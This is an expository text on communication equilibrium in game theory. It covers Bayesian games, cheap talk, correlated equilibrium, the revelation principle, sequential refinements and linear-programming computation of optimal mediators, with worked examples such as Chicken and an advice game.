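# Communication equilibrium: what players can achieve through a mediator and through talk alone

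## Private information, conversation and mediators

In game theory, a communication equilibrium is a solution concept for games in which players know different things. Each player privately reports what they know to a mediator who has no stake in the result. The mediator then privately recommends an action to each player, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand. Players may lie to the mediator, and they may ignore the recommendation. The arrangement is a communication equilibrium if each player does best by being sincere (reporting truthfully) and obedient (playing the recommended action), as long as the others are too.

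Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed communication equilibrium in the 1980s from John Harsanyi's way of modelling private information, published in 1967 and 1968, and Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974. This section explains both ideas, as well as plain conversation, the obvious alternative to using a mediator.

### Games with private information

Harsanyi's model, the Bayesian game, has a set of players, each with a set of possible actions and a set of possible types. Player i's type tᵢ is whatever that player privately knows when play begins. A common prior p gives the probability of every combination of types. Player i's payoff uᵢ(a, t) may depend on everybody's actions a and everybody's types t.

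Chance first draws each player's type from the prior. Each player sees only their own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of the others' types. All players then choose their actions simultaneously. Because everyone starts from the same prior, players can disagree about the probabilities only if they have seen different things.

A strategy sᵢ assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each of a player's types. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when no type of any player could do better by switching. In symbols, the action that player i takes on learning tᵢ must maximise

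Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t),

where the subscript −i stands for all the players except i and the sum runs over their possible types. It is Nash's old requirement that everyone respond best to everyone else, with the averaging over unknown types built in.

Suppose a sheriff faces an armed suspect who is a criminal with probability p and otherwise a civilian. A criminal gains by shooting whatever the sheriff does, and a civilian loses by it, so only the criminal type shoots. The sheriff loses 2 by holding fire against a criminal, loses 1 by shooting a civilian, and loses nothing otherwise. The sheriff's expected loss is therefore 1 − p from shooting and 2p from holding fire, so in equilibrium the sheriff shoots whenever p is above one third. The *outcome* of the game is the rule that gives the probability of each combination of actions for each combination of types. When p is above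 one third, the outcome is that both shoot if the suspect is a criminal, and only the sheriff shoots if the suspect is a civilian.

### Cheap talk

The civilian in that game would like to tell the sheriff that they are a civilian, but this would not help, because the criminal also wants the sheriff to hold fire and would say the same thing.

Messages of this sort are called cheap talk, which Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, defines as communication that is costless, non-binding, unverifiable and directly between the players. Koessler uses a small version of Michael Spence's labour-market model to show why the absence of cost matters. A worker's ability is 1 or 3, and an employer wants to pay a salary equal to ability. Education costs the able worker 1 and the less able worker 3. If the employer pays 3 to graduates and 1 to everyone else, the able worker nets 2 by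 studying and the less able worker nets 0, while either would get 1 without studying. Only the able worker studies, so the diploma is informative. If the employer instead paid 3 to anyone who said "my ability is high", the less able worker would say it too, because saying it costs nothing.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the listener is right to ignore them. In some games, no other kind of equilibrium exists. Wolitzky's examples are games of pure conflict and games in which the speaker wants the listener to take the same action whatever the truth is.

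Where interests overlap, talk can help both players even if the sender doesn't always tell the truth. In another of Koessler's examples there are two equally likely states, which only the sender knows, and the receiver has five actions. Two are bets on one state or the other, two are milder leanings, and one is a neutral middle course. The sender gets 3 from either leaning, 1 from either bet and 0 from the middle course, regardless of the state. The receiver takes the middle course with no information and bets with full information. If the sender uses two messages, one for each state, and sends the one that matches the true state only three times in four, the receiver is 75 per cent sure of the state and chooses the leaning towards it. The sender then gets 3, and the receiver expects 6, compared with 5 under no information and 10 under full disclosure.

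The sender in this equilibrium has to randomise, and will do so only if both messages give them the same expected payoff. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, the central restriction on a single round of talk is that an informed player must be indifferent between any two messages that they send with positive probability. This condition is hard to meet because it must hold separately for each type that mixes, and only the receiver's self-interested reaction can make it hold.

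### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Aumann's idea concerns players who start with no private information. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can give way or dare. The row driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Gives way | Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

On their own, the drivers have three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other gives way. In the third, each driver gives way with probability 2/3, each has an expected payoff of 14/3 (about 4.67), and they crash with probability 1/9.

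Suppose a third party draws one of the first three cells of the table, (6, 6), (2, 7) or (7, 2), with probability 1/3 each, and tells each driver only their own part. If both comply, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Neither driver can gain by disobeying if the other complies. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "give way", so daring brings 7 and giving way would bring 6. A driver who hears "give way" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation, so giving way is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

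Secrecy matters because if both drivers saw the whole draw, each would respond to (6, 6) by daring in the hope of 7. A public signal can only select among the Nash equilibria, which give the two drivers at most 28/3 in total, compared with 10 here. Drawing (6, 6) half the time and each of the other two cells a quarter of the time raises each driver's expected payoff from 5 to 5.25, at which point a driver who hears "give way" is indifferent about obeying.

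These numbers come from Aumann's own paper, where, as Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, recount, they sit in the corners of a larger game with three actions a side. There was no mediator in it. Aumann had a random device choose among A, B and C, with one player learning only whether A had come up and the other only whether C had. The players drew their own conclusions. A correlated equilibrium in this original sense is simply a Nash equilibrium of the game with such private signals added. It turns out that nothing is lost by having the signals be recommendations: whatever players can achieve with some elaborate device, they can also achieve with one that names an action to each of them and that they find it best to obey. So a probability distribution q over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium exactly when

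Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ, with the sum running over what the others may do. These conditions are linear in q, which makes correlated equilibria much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, so there is always at least one.

Forges and Ray list some cases in which players gain nothing from correlation, including two-person games of pure conflict and a standard model of competing firms, the Cournot oligopoly with linear demand and constant marginal costs. The only correlated equilibrium in this oligopoly is its unique Nash equilibrium.

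### Sending and listening

The third party in Chicken sends signals to the drivers but needs no information from them, because they have no private information. In a Bayesian game, a device that receives nothing from the players is limited because it cannot make its signals depend on their types. If it recommends a price to a buyer and a seller, the recommendation will be the same whether the goods are sound or rotten.

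In a communication equilibrium, the mediator also receives messages from the players. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe the general form of such a device, which takes a message from each player and sends messages back according to a fixed table of probabilities. The mediator knows only what the players report, cannot check it, and cannot enforce a recommendation. A player who speaks directly to another player passes on the whole message, whereas a mediator can blur it or sometimes withhold it, with probabilities to which everyone knows the mediator has committed. In Chicken, players only had to be willing to obey the mediator's recommendations. Here they must also want to tell the truth, and the exact conditions have to account for a player who lies first and then disobeys.

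### The advice game

A small game shows why players would want a mediator who listens. A sender is type A or type B with equal probability and can only talk. A receiver, who does not know the type, picks x, y or z. Each payoff pair lists the sender's payoff first.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Type B** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver wants to play x against type A, z against type B, and the safe choice y when unsure of the type. Type A also wants the receiver to play x. Type B likes y best but prefers x to z, so it would claim to be type A if the receiver believed such claims.

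Without communication, the receiver expects 3/2 from x, 2 from y and 3/2 from z, and therefore plays y and gets 2. The sender gets 0 as type A and 2 as type B, for an average of 1.

If the receiver puts probability μ on type A, then x is worth 3μ, y is worth 2 and z is worth 3(1 − μ). So x is best when μ is above 2/3, z is best when it is below 1/3, and y is best in between. At exactly 2/3 the receiver may randomise between x and y, and at exactly 1/3 between y and z. The receiver is never willing to mix x with z, whatever the value of μ.

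The sender now speaks once before the receiver chooses. Honesty fails because type B would get z and a payoff of 0 by admitting its type, but x and a payoff of 1 by claiming to be type A. A scheme in which type B admits its type only some of the time, as in Koessler's example, also fails, as does every other scheme of this kind.

To see why, take any equilibrium of the one-round game, with any number of messages and any randomising. The receiver's beliefs after the messages must average to the prior of 1/2, so at least one message leaves μ at 1/2 or higher. The receiver answers that message with x, y or a mixture of the two. Type A can therefore be sure of at least 0, and will never send a message that the receiver might answer with z. Among the remaining messages, type A always sends one that makes x most likely. If several tie, the receiver responds to them all in the same way.

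Any message that draws a different response must then come from type B alone. The receiver would recognize type B and play z, giving type B 0. Type B would get at least 1 by copying type A, because the receiver would then play x or y. So type B copies type A, and every message in use draws the same response. A response that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. Here the average is 1/2, where only y is best, so the receiver always plays y, as it would without communication.

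This argument applies only to one round of talk, because it relies on the receiver acting immediately after a single message, on a single belief. In a longer conversation, an early message can lead to a lottery over how the talk continues. That lottery may well combine a chance of x with a chance of z, which no one-round response can do. Forges describes a similar game in which a second round of disclosure leaves the informed player better off, whatever their type.

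Communication can also become possible when messages sometimes get lost. Blume and colleagues credit Myerson's 1991 textbook with the first discussion of this, in a game that also has two states and three actions and in which direct, reliable messages are useless. The sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and releases it in just one of the two states. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt makes communication possible. Both players end up better off than with a messenger who always gets through. A mediator can have the same effect by losing some reports on purpose, and in the advice game, too, the right mediator gives both players a higher payoff on average than silence does.

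A device that only sends signals would not by itself help the receiver in the advice game, because its signals would leave the odds at one half and the receiver would still choose y. The gain comes from a mediator who hears the sender and does not repeat everything. Such a mediator may be hard to find or trust, but players can usually talk to each other for as long as they like. In the advice game, and in Bayesian games in general, what can players gain from a mediator, and when can they gain the same just by talking?

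## Writing down the truth-telling and obedience conditions

Finding out what a mediator can achieve requires an exact test of whether players will tell the mediator the truth and then follow the advice. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, break the mediated game into five steps:

1. Chance draws the players' types from the prior p, and each player sees only their own.
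2. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator. The report may be false.
3. The mediator draws a combination of actions a from a lottery q(a | reported types).
4. The mediator tells each player only that player's own part of a.
5. The players choose their actions simultaneously. Their payoffs depend on what they actually do and on their true types.

The players know q beforehand. One can picture it as a table with a row for each combination of reports, and each row lists the probability of each combination of actions.

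A player in this game decides what to report and what to do after each recommendation. The mediator's rule q is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by changing either decision, or both, while everyone else is sincere and obedient:

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(a | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(a; t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(a | t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(r(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ; t)

for every player i, every true type tᵢ, every report t′ᵢ and every rule r. Both sums run over the others' possible types t₋ᵢ and over all combinations of actions a.

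The left side is the payoff type tᵢ expects from being sincere and obedient. The right side is the payoff the same type expects from reporting t′ᵢ and then playing r(aᵢ) when recommended aᵢ. The rule r assigns an action to each recommendation, so a player can obey some recommendations and disobey others. A lie changes only the row of the table from which the mediator draws, since the player's beliefs p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) and payoffs uᵢ still depend on the true type.

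The inequality covers disobedience alone when t′ᵢ equals tᵢ, and lying alone when r leaves every recommendation unchanged. A mediator who could verify reports, or who already knew the types, would only have to deter disobedience. *The power of mediators* (2025) calls the outcomes that meet this weaker condition Bayesian solutions.

A player with three types and three actions has 27 possible rules r and therefore 243 combinations of true type, report and rule. Checking a given q takes less work than testing every combination, because a liar's best rule can be found one recommendation at a time, by working out what the liar learns about the others from each recommendation and choosing the best action given that information.

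### Lying and disobeying together

In the advice game, nobody can both lie and disobey, because the sender has no action to choose and the receiver has no type to report. When a player has both a type and an action, it is no longer enough to check that the player can't gain by lying alone or by disobeying alone.

Suppose a firm has a project that is sound or hopeless with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. An investor pays or declines, and at the same time the firm builds or idles. The firm's payoff comes first.

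| | Investor pays | Investor declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound firm builds** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sound firm idles** | 2, −2 | 1, 0 |
| **Hopeless firm builds** | 0, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Hopeless firm idles** | 2, −2 | 1, 0 |

The investor profits only when a sound firm builds with the money. The obvious rule for a mediator is to recommend "build" and "pay" when the firm reports that it is sound, and "idle" and "decline" when it reports that it is hopeless. The investor does best to obey. "Pay" means that a sound firm is about to build, so paying brings 1 and declining brings 0. "Decline" means that the firm is hopeless, so paying would lose 2. A sound firm that is sincere and obedient gets 3, the most it can get in this game.

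The hopeless firm's options are as follows.

| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports "hopeless"** | 1 | −1 |
| **Reports "sound"** | 0 | 2 |

If it tells the truth and obeys, it gets 1. If it tells the truth and disobeys, it builds without money and gets −1. If it lies and obeys, it builds a hopeless project with the investor's money and gets 0. But if it lies and disobeys, by claiming to be sound, letting the investor pay and then idling, it gets 2. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) therefore calls the full inequality a "double-deviation constraint".

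No other mediation rule would help here. A hopeless firm does better by idling whatever the investor does, so its expected payoff is 1 plus the probability that the investor pays. It therefore sends whichever report makes payment more likely, and it will report honestly only if the mediator has the investor pay hopeless firms at least as often as sound ones. At least half of all payments then go to hopeless firms. The investor gains at most 1 from a sound firm and loses 2 on a hopeless one, so an investor told to pay expects to lose at least 1/2 and will disobey. In every communication equilibrium of this game, therefore, the investor declines and the firm idles, even though a rule under which every sound project goes ahead would pass the separate checks.

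### The revelation principle

So far the mediator has only asked players for their types and recommended actions. Players might instead exchange letters for a week, speak through several go-betweens, or use an unreliable messenger like Myerson's carrier pigeon. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to study these arrangements one by one. If some way of communicating has a Nash equilibrium with a certain outcome, then the simple mediator can produce the same outcome with sincere and obedient players.

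In the proof, a mediator simulates an arbitrary equilibrium of an arbitrary communication scheme. The equilibrium strategies specify what each type of each player sends at every point, given what that player has seen so far, and which action the player finally takes. The players report their types to the mediator, who runs the whole exchange in private. The mediator plays each player's part as the equilibrium strategy prescribes for the reported type, plays the parts of any go-betweens, and makes any random draws needed. The mediator then recommends to each real player the action their simulated counterpart chose.

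If everyone is sincere and obedient, each combination of types leads to each combination of actions with the same probability as in the original scheme. If instead one player of type tᵢ reports t′ᵢ and then applies a rule r to the recommendation, the result is the same as if that player had talked as type t′ᵢ throughout the original scheme and then played r(aᵢ) whenever type t′ᵢ would have played aᵢ. The player was free to do this in the original scheme, and since the original strategies were an equilibrium, it would not have raised the player's expected payoff. The deviation therefore doesn't raise it in the new scheme either, which is what the inequality above requires.

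The mediator leaves players fewer ways to cheat than a real conversation does. In conversation, a player could start out talking like one type and switch halfway. In the simulation, the player submits one report and has no further influence on what is said. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, make the argument using personal mediators, agents who each do the talking for one player. Players have no reason to mislead an agent they control, and merging the agents into one central mediator only takes away that control. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe earlier proofs of the general result as convincing but informal, and supply a formal one.

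Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, apply the principle both to equilibria with a mediator and to equilibria in which players talk directly over many rounds. In their setup, if a player refuses to report, the mediator proceeds as if that player had reported some default type, so silence counts as one of the possible lies. In one of their examples, two players each have a type of 0 or 1, all combinations are equally likely, and each player earns 1 by choosing the action that matches the other's type. Without communication, each player's expected payoff is 1/2. If the players tell each other their types, each gets 1. The direct mediator that replaces this conversation collects both types and recommends to each player the action that matches the other's reported type.

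For the firm and the investor, no mediator can get the investor to pay in equilibrium. By the principle, a mediator could reproduce the payments from any equilibrium with talk, so talk, with or without go-betweens, cannot get the investor to pay either.

A mediator can achieve whatever players can achieve by talking, but the reverse may be false. The principle also doesn't guarantee that players will be sincere and obedient when they could be, because the mediated game, like cheap talk, always has a babbling equilibrium. Vida and Forges point out that the simulation also has a drawback that payoffs don't reflect: the mediator learns every player's type, whereas in a conversation players may be able to keep some of their information private.

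### Who contributed what

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its scientific background to the economics prize Myerson shared that year, credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle, from 1973. Several researchers, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian games in the late 1970s. Most of this work concerned problems such as voting or allocating goods, where people report information and an institution then decides.

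Myerson's 1982 paper added the obedience condition. According to *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024), it dealt with agents who have private information and also choose actions, under a principal who designs the rules. The principal therefore had to secure obedience as well as honesty. Myerson's paper also introduced a model with several principals, each dealing with their own agents, though it is better known for its version of the revelation principle.

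The 1982 paper covered play in a single stage. In *An approach to communication equilibria*, Forges (1986) extended the principle to games with several stages, in which players can repeatedly learn, communicate and act, using Nash equilibrium as the standard of rational play. Myerson (1986) studied the same class of games but also required players to behave sensibly after events that were not supposed to happen. He called the resulting concept sequential communication equilibrium.

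### Mixing equilibria, and a floor under payoffs

The inequality only multiplies the probabilities q by fixed numbers, so if two rules q and q′ both satisfy it, any weighted average of them does too. The set of communication equilibria is therefore convex. The mediator could carry out such an average by secretly tossing a weighted coin and using q or q′ depending on how it lands. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the set is a compact polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, one for each inequality that binds. We can therefore search for the best equilibrium by linear programming.

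The set of communication equilibria also contains every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game without communication. To reproduce one, the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently from the strategy that the equilibrium prescribes for the reported type. A player's report then has no effect on what the others do, and the recommendation reveals nothing about them. A player who lies only gets a recommendation meant for another type. Since a finite Bayesian game always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, it always has a communication equilibrium.

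If each player has only one possible type, there is nothing to report, and the inequality reduces to Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium.

The other consequence is a lower limit on what each player gets. Vida and Forges derive it from a deviation that they call non-participation: a player reports some fixed type t′ᵢ whatever the truth is, and plays a fixed action b whatever the mediator recommends. To this player, the others now look as if they were following a strategy y that depends only on their own types, with y(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) equal to the probability that the mediator recommends a₋ᵢ after the reports t′ᵢ and t₋ᵢ. Since the deviation cannot pay in equilibrium, each type tᵢ must already be getting at least

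max over b of Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · y(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ; t).

Payoffs that meet this condition for some y are called interim individually rational, where "interim" means that players judge them after learning their own types. One can think of y as a punishment the others would impose on a player who walked out. It has to be the same for all of that player's types, because the others don't know which type they are punishing. With two players and one type each, the condition becomes the familiar one that neither player gets less than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to.

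In the advice game, the receiver can always ignore the mediator and play the safe action y, so every communication equilibrium gives the receiver at least 2. The sender's protection is much weaker. The receiver's harshest option is to play z every time, which gives −1 to type A and 0 to type B. Full disclosure meets both minimums, giving the two types 2 and 0, but it is not a communication equilibrium because type B would claim to be type A. Interim individual rationality can therefore rule outcomes out, but an outcome that satisfies it must still be checked against the full inequality.

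### Threats that nobody would carry out

These conditions are based on Nash equilibrium, which requires players to choose their best strategy given what they expect the others to do, but doesn't require them to act in their own interest after an event of probability zero. A threat that nobody would want to carry out can therefore deter a player from deviating. The usual remedy is sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires players to act in their own interest even after unexpected events, with beliefs that make sense if everyone has a tiny chance of making mistakes.

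In many Bayesian games, the stricter standard does not change what players can achieve. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, show that if every combination of types has positive probability, players can reach every communication equilibrium as a sequential equilibrium too. A sincere player can explain any recommendation by some possible combination of the others' types, so no recommendation comes as a surprise. A player who lied might receive a recommendation that would be foolish to obey, but can disobey it.

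The problem arises when some combinations of types are impossible, which is common. For example, two players who have seen the same document cannot have types that disagree about its contents. In one of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, a decider of type G or H chooses a, b or c, and an informant of type g or h can only talk. H and h never occur together, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The decider's payoff is listed first.

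| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G and g** | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **G and h** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **H and g** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The decider would like to play a in the first row, c in the second and b in the third, for a payoff of 1 every time. A mediator who recommends exactly this must rely on the informant's report, and an informant of type g is tempted to claim to be h. Against a G decider, that lie changes the recommendation from a to c and raises the informant's payoff from 0 to 2. To prevent this, the mediator recommends a whenever the reports are H and h. Half the time, the lying informant faces an H decider, who then plays a instead of b, and the informant gets −1 instead of 1. The informant's expected payoff is (0 + 1)/2 from telling the truth and (2 − 1)/2 from lying. These are equal, so the informant is willing to be honest.

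But an H decider knows that the informant must be type g, and so that a brings −1 and b brings 1. No sensible H decider would obey a recommendation to play a. The inequality does not reflect this because the recommendation never arises when the players are sincere. Once an H decider always plays b, the informant can lie without risk. Both types of informant want a G decider to play c, so each would report whichever type gets c more often. The decider's action then cannot depend on the informant's type, and the decider's expected payoff falls from 1 to 2/3, the same as without communication.

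In that example, only the equilibrium fails, and a mediator who asks for types and recommends actions is still general enough. In Gerardi and Myerson's second example, such a mediator is not general enough. The mediator has to recommend sometimes a and sometimes b after an impossible combination of reports. The player who hears these recommendations must have the same beliefs about the other player's type after both, since the same false report lies behind them. But a is only worth playing if one of the other player's types has a probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and b only if that probability is between 1/9 and 1/3. Gerardi and Myerson solve the problem by letting the other player send two extra messages that do not correspond to any type. The player can then explain an unexpected a and an unexpected b differently, and hold different beliefs after each.

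### Play in several stages

When players act more than once, they report to the direct mediator at every stage what they have just learned and what they last did, and the mediator recommends their next action. Treating each player's complete plan for the game as a single action, and having the mediator recommend a plan at the start, can rule out outcomes that stage-by-stage recommendations would achieve. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, show this with a two-stage game and a mediator who sees everything. One player moves first, and the other moves second without having seen the first move. If the mediator recommends whole plans at the start, the only possible outcome gives each player 1. If the mediator can wait to see whether the first player obeyed before advising the second, the first player can get 5/2 and the second still gets 1.

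Forges showed that the revelation principle still holds in multistage games when the solution concept is Nash equilibrium, but Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that it does not hold in general for sequential equilibrium.

In their example, a first player chooses A, B or C, and the mediator, who also acts in this game, chooses A or B. The first player gains 1 if their choices differ, and loses 3 by choosing C. A second player then learns whether the choices differed and can punish the first player, who loses 1. The second player also loses 1 by punishing, unless the first player chose C and a fair coin that only the first player saw came up heads. The aim is for the first player and the mediator to both choose A half the time and both choose B half the time, with no punishment. The first player could gain 1 by switching, so the second player has to be ready to punish if the choices differ.

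The second player will punish only if certain that the first player chose C and saw heads. A direct mediator cannot create this belief. The mediator can never recommend C, because the first player would not obey. A first player who chose C by mistake would then report whatever made punishment least likely, so a recommendation to punish is no evidence for heads over tails. The second player therefore puts the probability of C and heads at no more than 1/2, and does not punish.

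One extra message solves the problem. With a tiny probability, the mediator gives the first player a "free pass", which is a promise that almost certainly no punishment will follow. A player with a free pass has no reason to lie. If the second player now hears "punish", one possible explanation is that the mediator gave a free pass by mistake, the first player chose C by mistake and honestly reported it along with heads, and the mediator then broke the promise by mistake. Sugaya and Wolitzky give this sequence a probability of the order of 1/k³, and a slip by a first player without a free pass a probability of the order of 1/k⁴. As k grows, both become negligible, but the first becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the second. The second player is then certain of C and heads, and willing to punish. The mediator never issues a free pass in equilibrium, but the possibility of one is enough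 to support the punishment.

Considering only the direct mediator still gives the correct set of possible outcomes. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that players can reach an outcome in sequential equilibrium, under some communication scheme, exactly when sincere and obedient players can reach it in a Nash equilibrium that never uses what Myerson called codominated actions. A codominated action is one that a player could not justify by any belief consistent with their own information and with the others avoiding codominated actions later on. So one can delete these actions and apply the ordinary conditions to what is left. The revelation principle still holds for sequential equilibrium in several important classes of games, including single-player games and games in which players have private information but no hidden actions.

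### When reporting has a cost

The simulation argument assumes that payoffs depend only on types and actions. If players also care about how much they have to say or work out, replacing a conversation with a report changes their payoffs, and the argument no longer holds.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give an example with two players whose types are strings of n binary digits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. Each player gets 1 for correctly guessing whether the strings are identical, provided they have communicated fewer than k + 2 digits, and 0 otherwise. If n is 1,000 and k is 10, each player can send the first 11 digits to a mediator, who tells both whether the two sets match. Different strings agree in at most 10 places, so the sets match only if the strings are identical, and both players get 1. A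 player who reported the full type would send 1,000 digits and get 0, so no mediator can make full reporting an equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass count computing time against a player's payoff in the same way, and credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with a similar point in 2004. A player may be able to work out their type in principle but prefer not to. A mediator who requires the player to report it may then achieve less than one who asks an easier question.

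## Computing the best communication equilibrium

Silence always passes the truth-telling and obedience test, so there is always at least one communication equilibrium. The best one is the rule q that maximises a chosen objective, such as one player's expected payoff or the sum of all players' expected payoffs.

This search is a linear program: it maximises a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities q(a | t) in the mediator's table. They must be non-negative, sum to 1 in each row, and satisfy the inequality from the previous section. Expected payoffs are linear in q, so any weighted sum of them can be the objective.

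### Fewer inequalities

The difficulty is the number of rules r that a disobedient player might follow. A player with three types and ten actions has nine pairs of true and reported type and 10¹⁰ rules, which gives 90 billion inequalities for that player.

The way round this is the shortcut for checking a given q, which finds a liar's best rule one recommendation at a time. For each true type tᵢ, report t′ᵢ and recommendation aᵢ, add an extra unknown m(tᵢ, t′ᵢ, aᵢ) and require

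m(tᵢ, t′ᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ; t)

for every action bᵢ, with the sum running over the others' types and actions. The right side is what the liar gets from playing bᵢ on hearing aᵢ, multiplied by the chance of hearing aᵢ at all. So m is at least as large as the liar's best payoff from that recommendation. One further inequality for each pair of types then says that lying does not pay:

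Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(a | t) · uᵢ(a; t) ≥ Σ m(tᵢ, t′ᵢ, aᵢ),

where the sum on the right runs over the recommendations aᵢ.

The two formulations allow exactly the same rules q. If some m satisfies the new inequalities, then under any rule r the liar gets at most the sum of the m's, which is at most the payoff from honesty. Conversely, if q passes the original test, setting each m equal to the liar's best payoff from that recommendation satisfies the new inequalities. The player with ten actions and three types now needs 900 inequalities of the first kind and nine of the second, instead of 90 billion. In general, each player needs about |Tᵢ|²|Aᵢ|² inequalities, where |Tᵢ| and |Aᵢ| are the numbers of types and actions.

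Myerson's 1982 linear program did not need the extra unknowns. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates it as a problem in which a single agent reports a type, sees what the principal does, and then acts. The agent's best disobedient action depends only on the principal's action and the agent's true type, so one can work it out beforehand and put its payoff into the constraint as a number. With several players, a player's best response to a recommendation depends on what the player can infer from it about the others, and therefore on q, which is still unknown.

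Economists and computer scientists have used similar devices in related problems. In *Communication in Private-Information Models*, Prescott (2003) studied an agent who learns a private preference and then takes a hidden action, and found that separately tracking the payoffs from deviating makes the program much smaller. *Online Information Acquisition* (2023) uses auxiliary variables for agents who can both disobey a recommendation and misreport what they then observe.

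None of this shrinks q, a table with an entry for every combination of types and actions. With two types and two actions per player, there are about a million unknowns for ten players and about a trillion for twenty. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) reports the same exponential growth for a program that computes a related equilibrium.

### The receiver's best mediator in the advice game

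The advice game is small enough to solve by hand. Let xA be the probability that the mediator recommends x after a report of A, with yA, zA, xB, yB and zB defined in the same way. The three probabilities for each report sum to 1, so four of the six, two for each report, determine the rest.

Type B gets 2 from y, 1 from x and 0 from z. Its expected payoff is therefore 2 − xB − 2zB if it is honest and 2 − xA − 2zA if it claims to be type A. It is willing to be honest if

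xA + 2zA − xB − 2zB ≥ 0.

A receiver who hears "y" can obey and get 2, or play z and get 3 against type B and nothing against type A. Obeying is at least as good if the sender is type A with probability 1/3 or more, which means 2yA ≥ yB, or

1 − 2xA − 2zA + xB + zB ≥ 0.

The remaining conditions are that type A is honest and that the receiver obeys in the other cases. For instance, a receiver who hears "x" will obey only if they think type A is at least twice as likely as type B, so xA ≥ 2xB.

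The receiver can always have 2 by playing y. Compared with that, a correct bet on the type gains 1 and a wrong one loses 2, so an obedient receiver expects

2 + (xA − 2zA − 2xB + zB)/2.

The best rule for the receiver is this one.

| Report | Recommends x | Recommends y | Recommends z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The receiver hears "x" only when the sender is type A and "z" only when the sender is type B, so obeying either recommendation earns the receiver 3. After "y" the sender is type A with probability 1/3, which leaves the receiver just willing to play y. The receiver plays x or z half the time and gets 3, and plays y the other half and gets 2, for an average of 2.5. Type A gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 by being honest and would get −1/3 by lying. Type B also gets 4/3 by being honest but would get the same by lying, 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so it is just willing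 to be honest.

To prove that no mediator can do better, call the left sides of the two displayed inequalities C₁ and C₂, and let G be the bracket in the receiver's payoff. Adding the three expressions cancels most of the terms:

G + C₁ + C₂ = 1 − 2zA − 2xB.

In any communication equilibrium, C₁, C₂, zA and xB are all at least zero, so G is at most 1 and the receiver's payoff is at most 2.5. The payoff reaches 2.5 only if all four quantities are zero. Solving the resulting equations gives the same table, so the receiver's best mediator is unique.

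C₁ and C₂ each have a weight of 1 in this sum. Such weights, called multipliers, exist for every linear program that has a solution, and they certify that the solution is optimal. They also give the rate at which the optimal value improves as each constraint is relaxed. Suppose lying lowered type B's payoff by 0.1. C₁ could then fall to −0.1, G could rise to 1.1, and the receiver could get 2.55. The mediator would do this by recommending x with probability 0.7 after A and z with probability 0.4 after B.

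### Why the mediator has to randomise

In the advice game, a mediator who always gave the same answer to the same report could achieve nothing. If the answers to A and B were the same, the receiver would learn nothing and would follow only a recommendation of y. If the answers differed, the receiver would learn the type and would follow them only if they were x for A and z for B, but then type B would claim to be type A.

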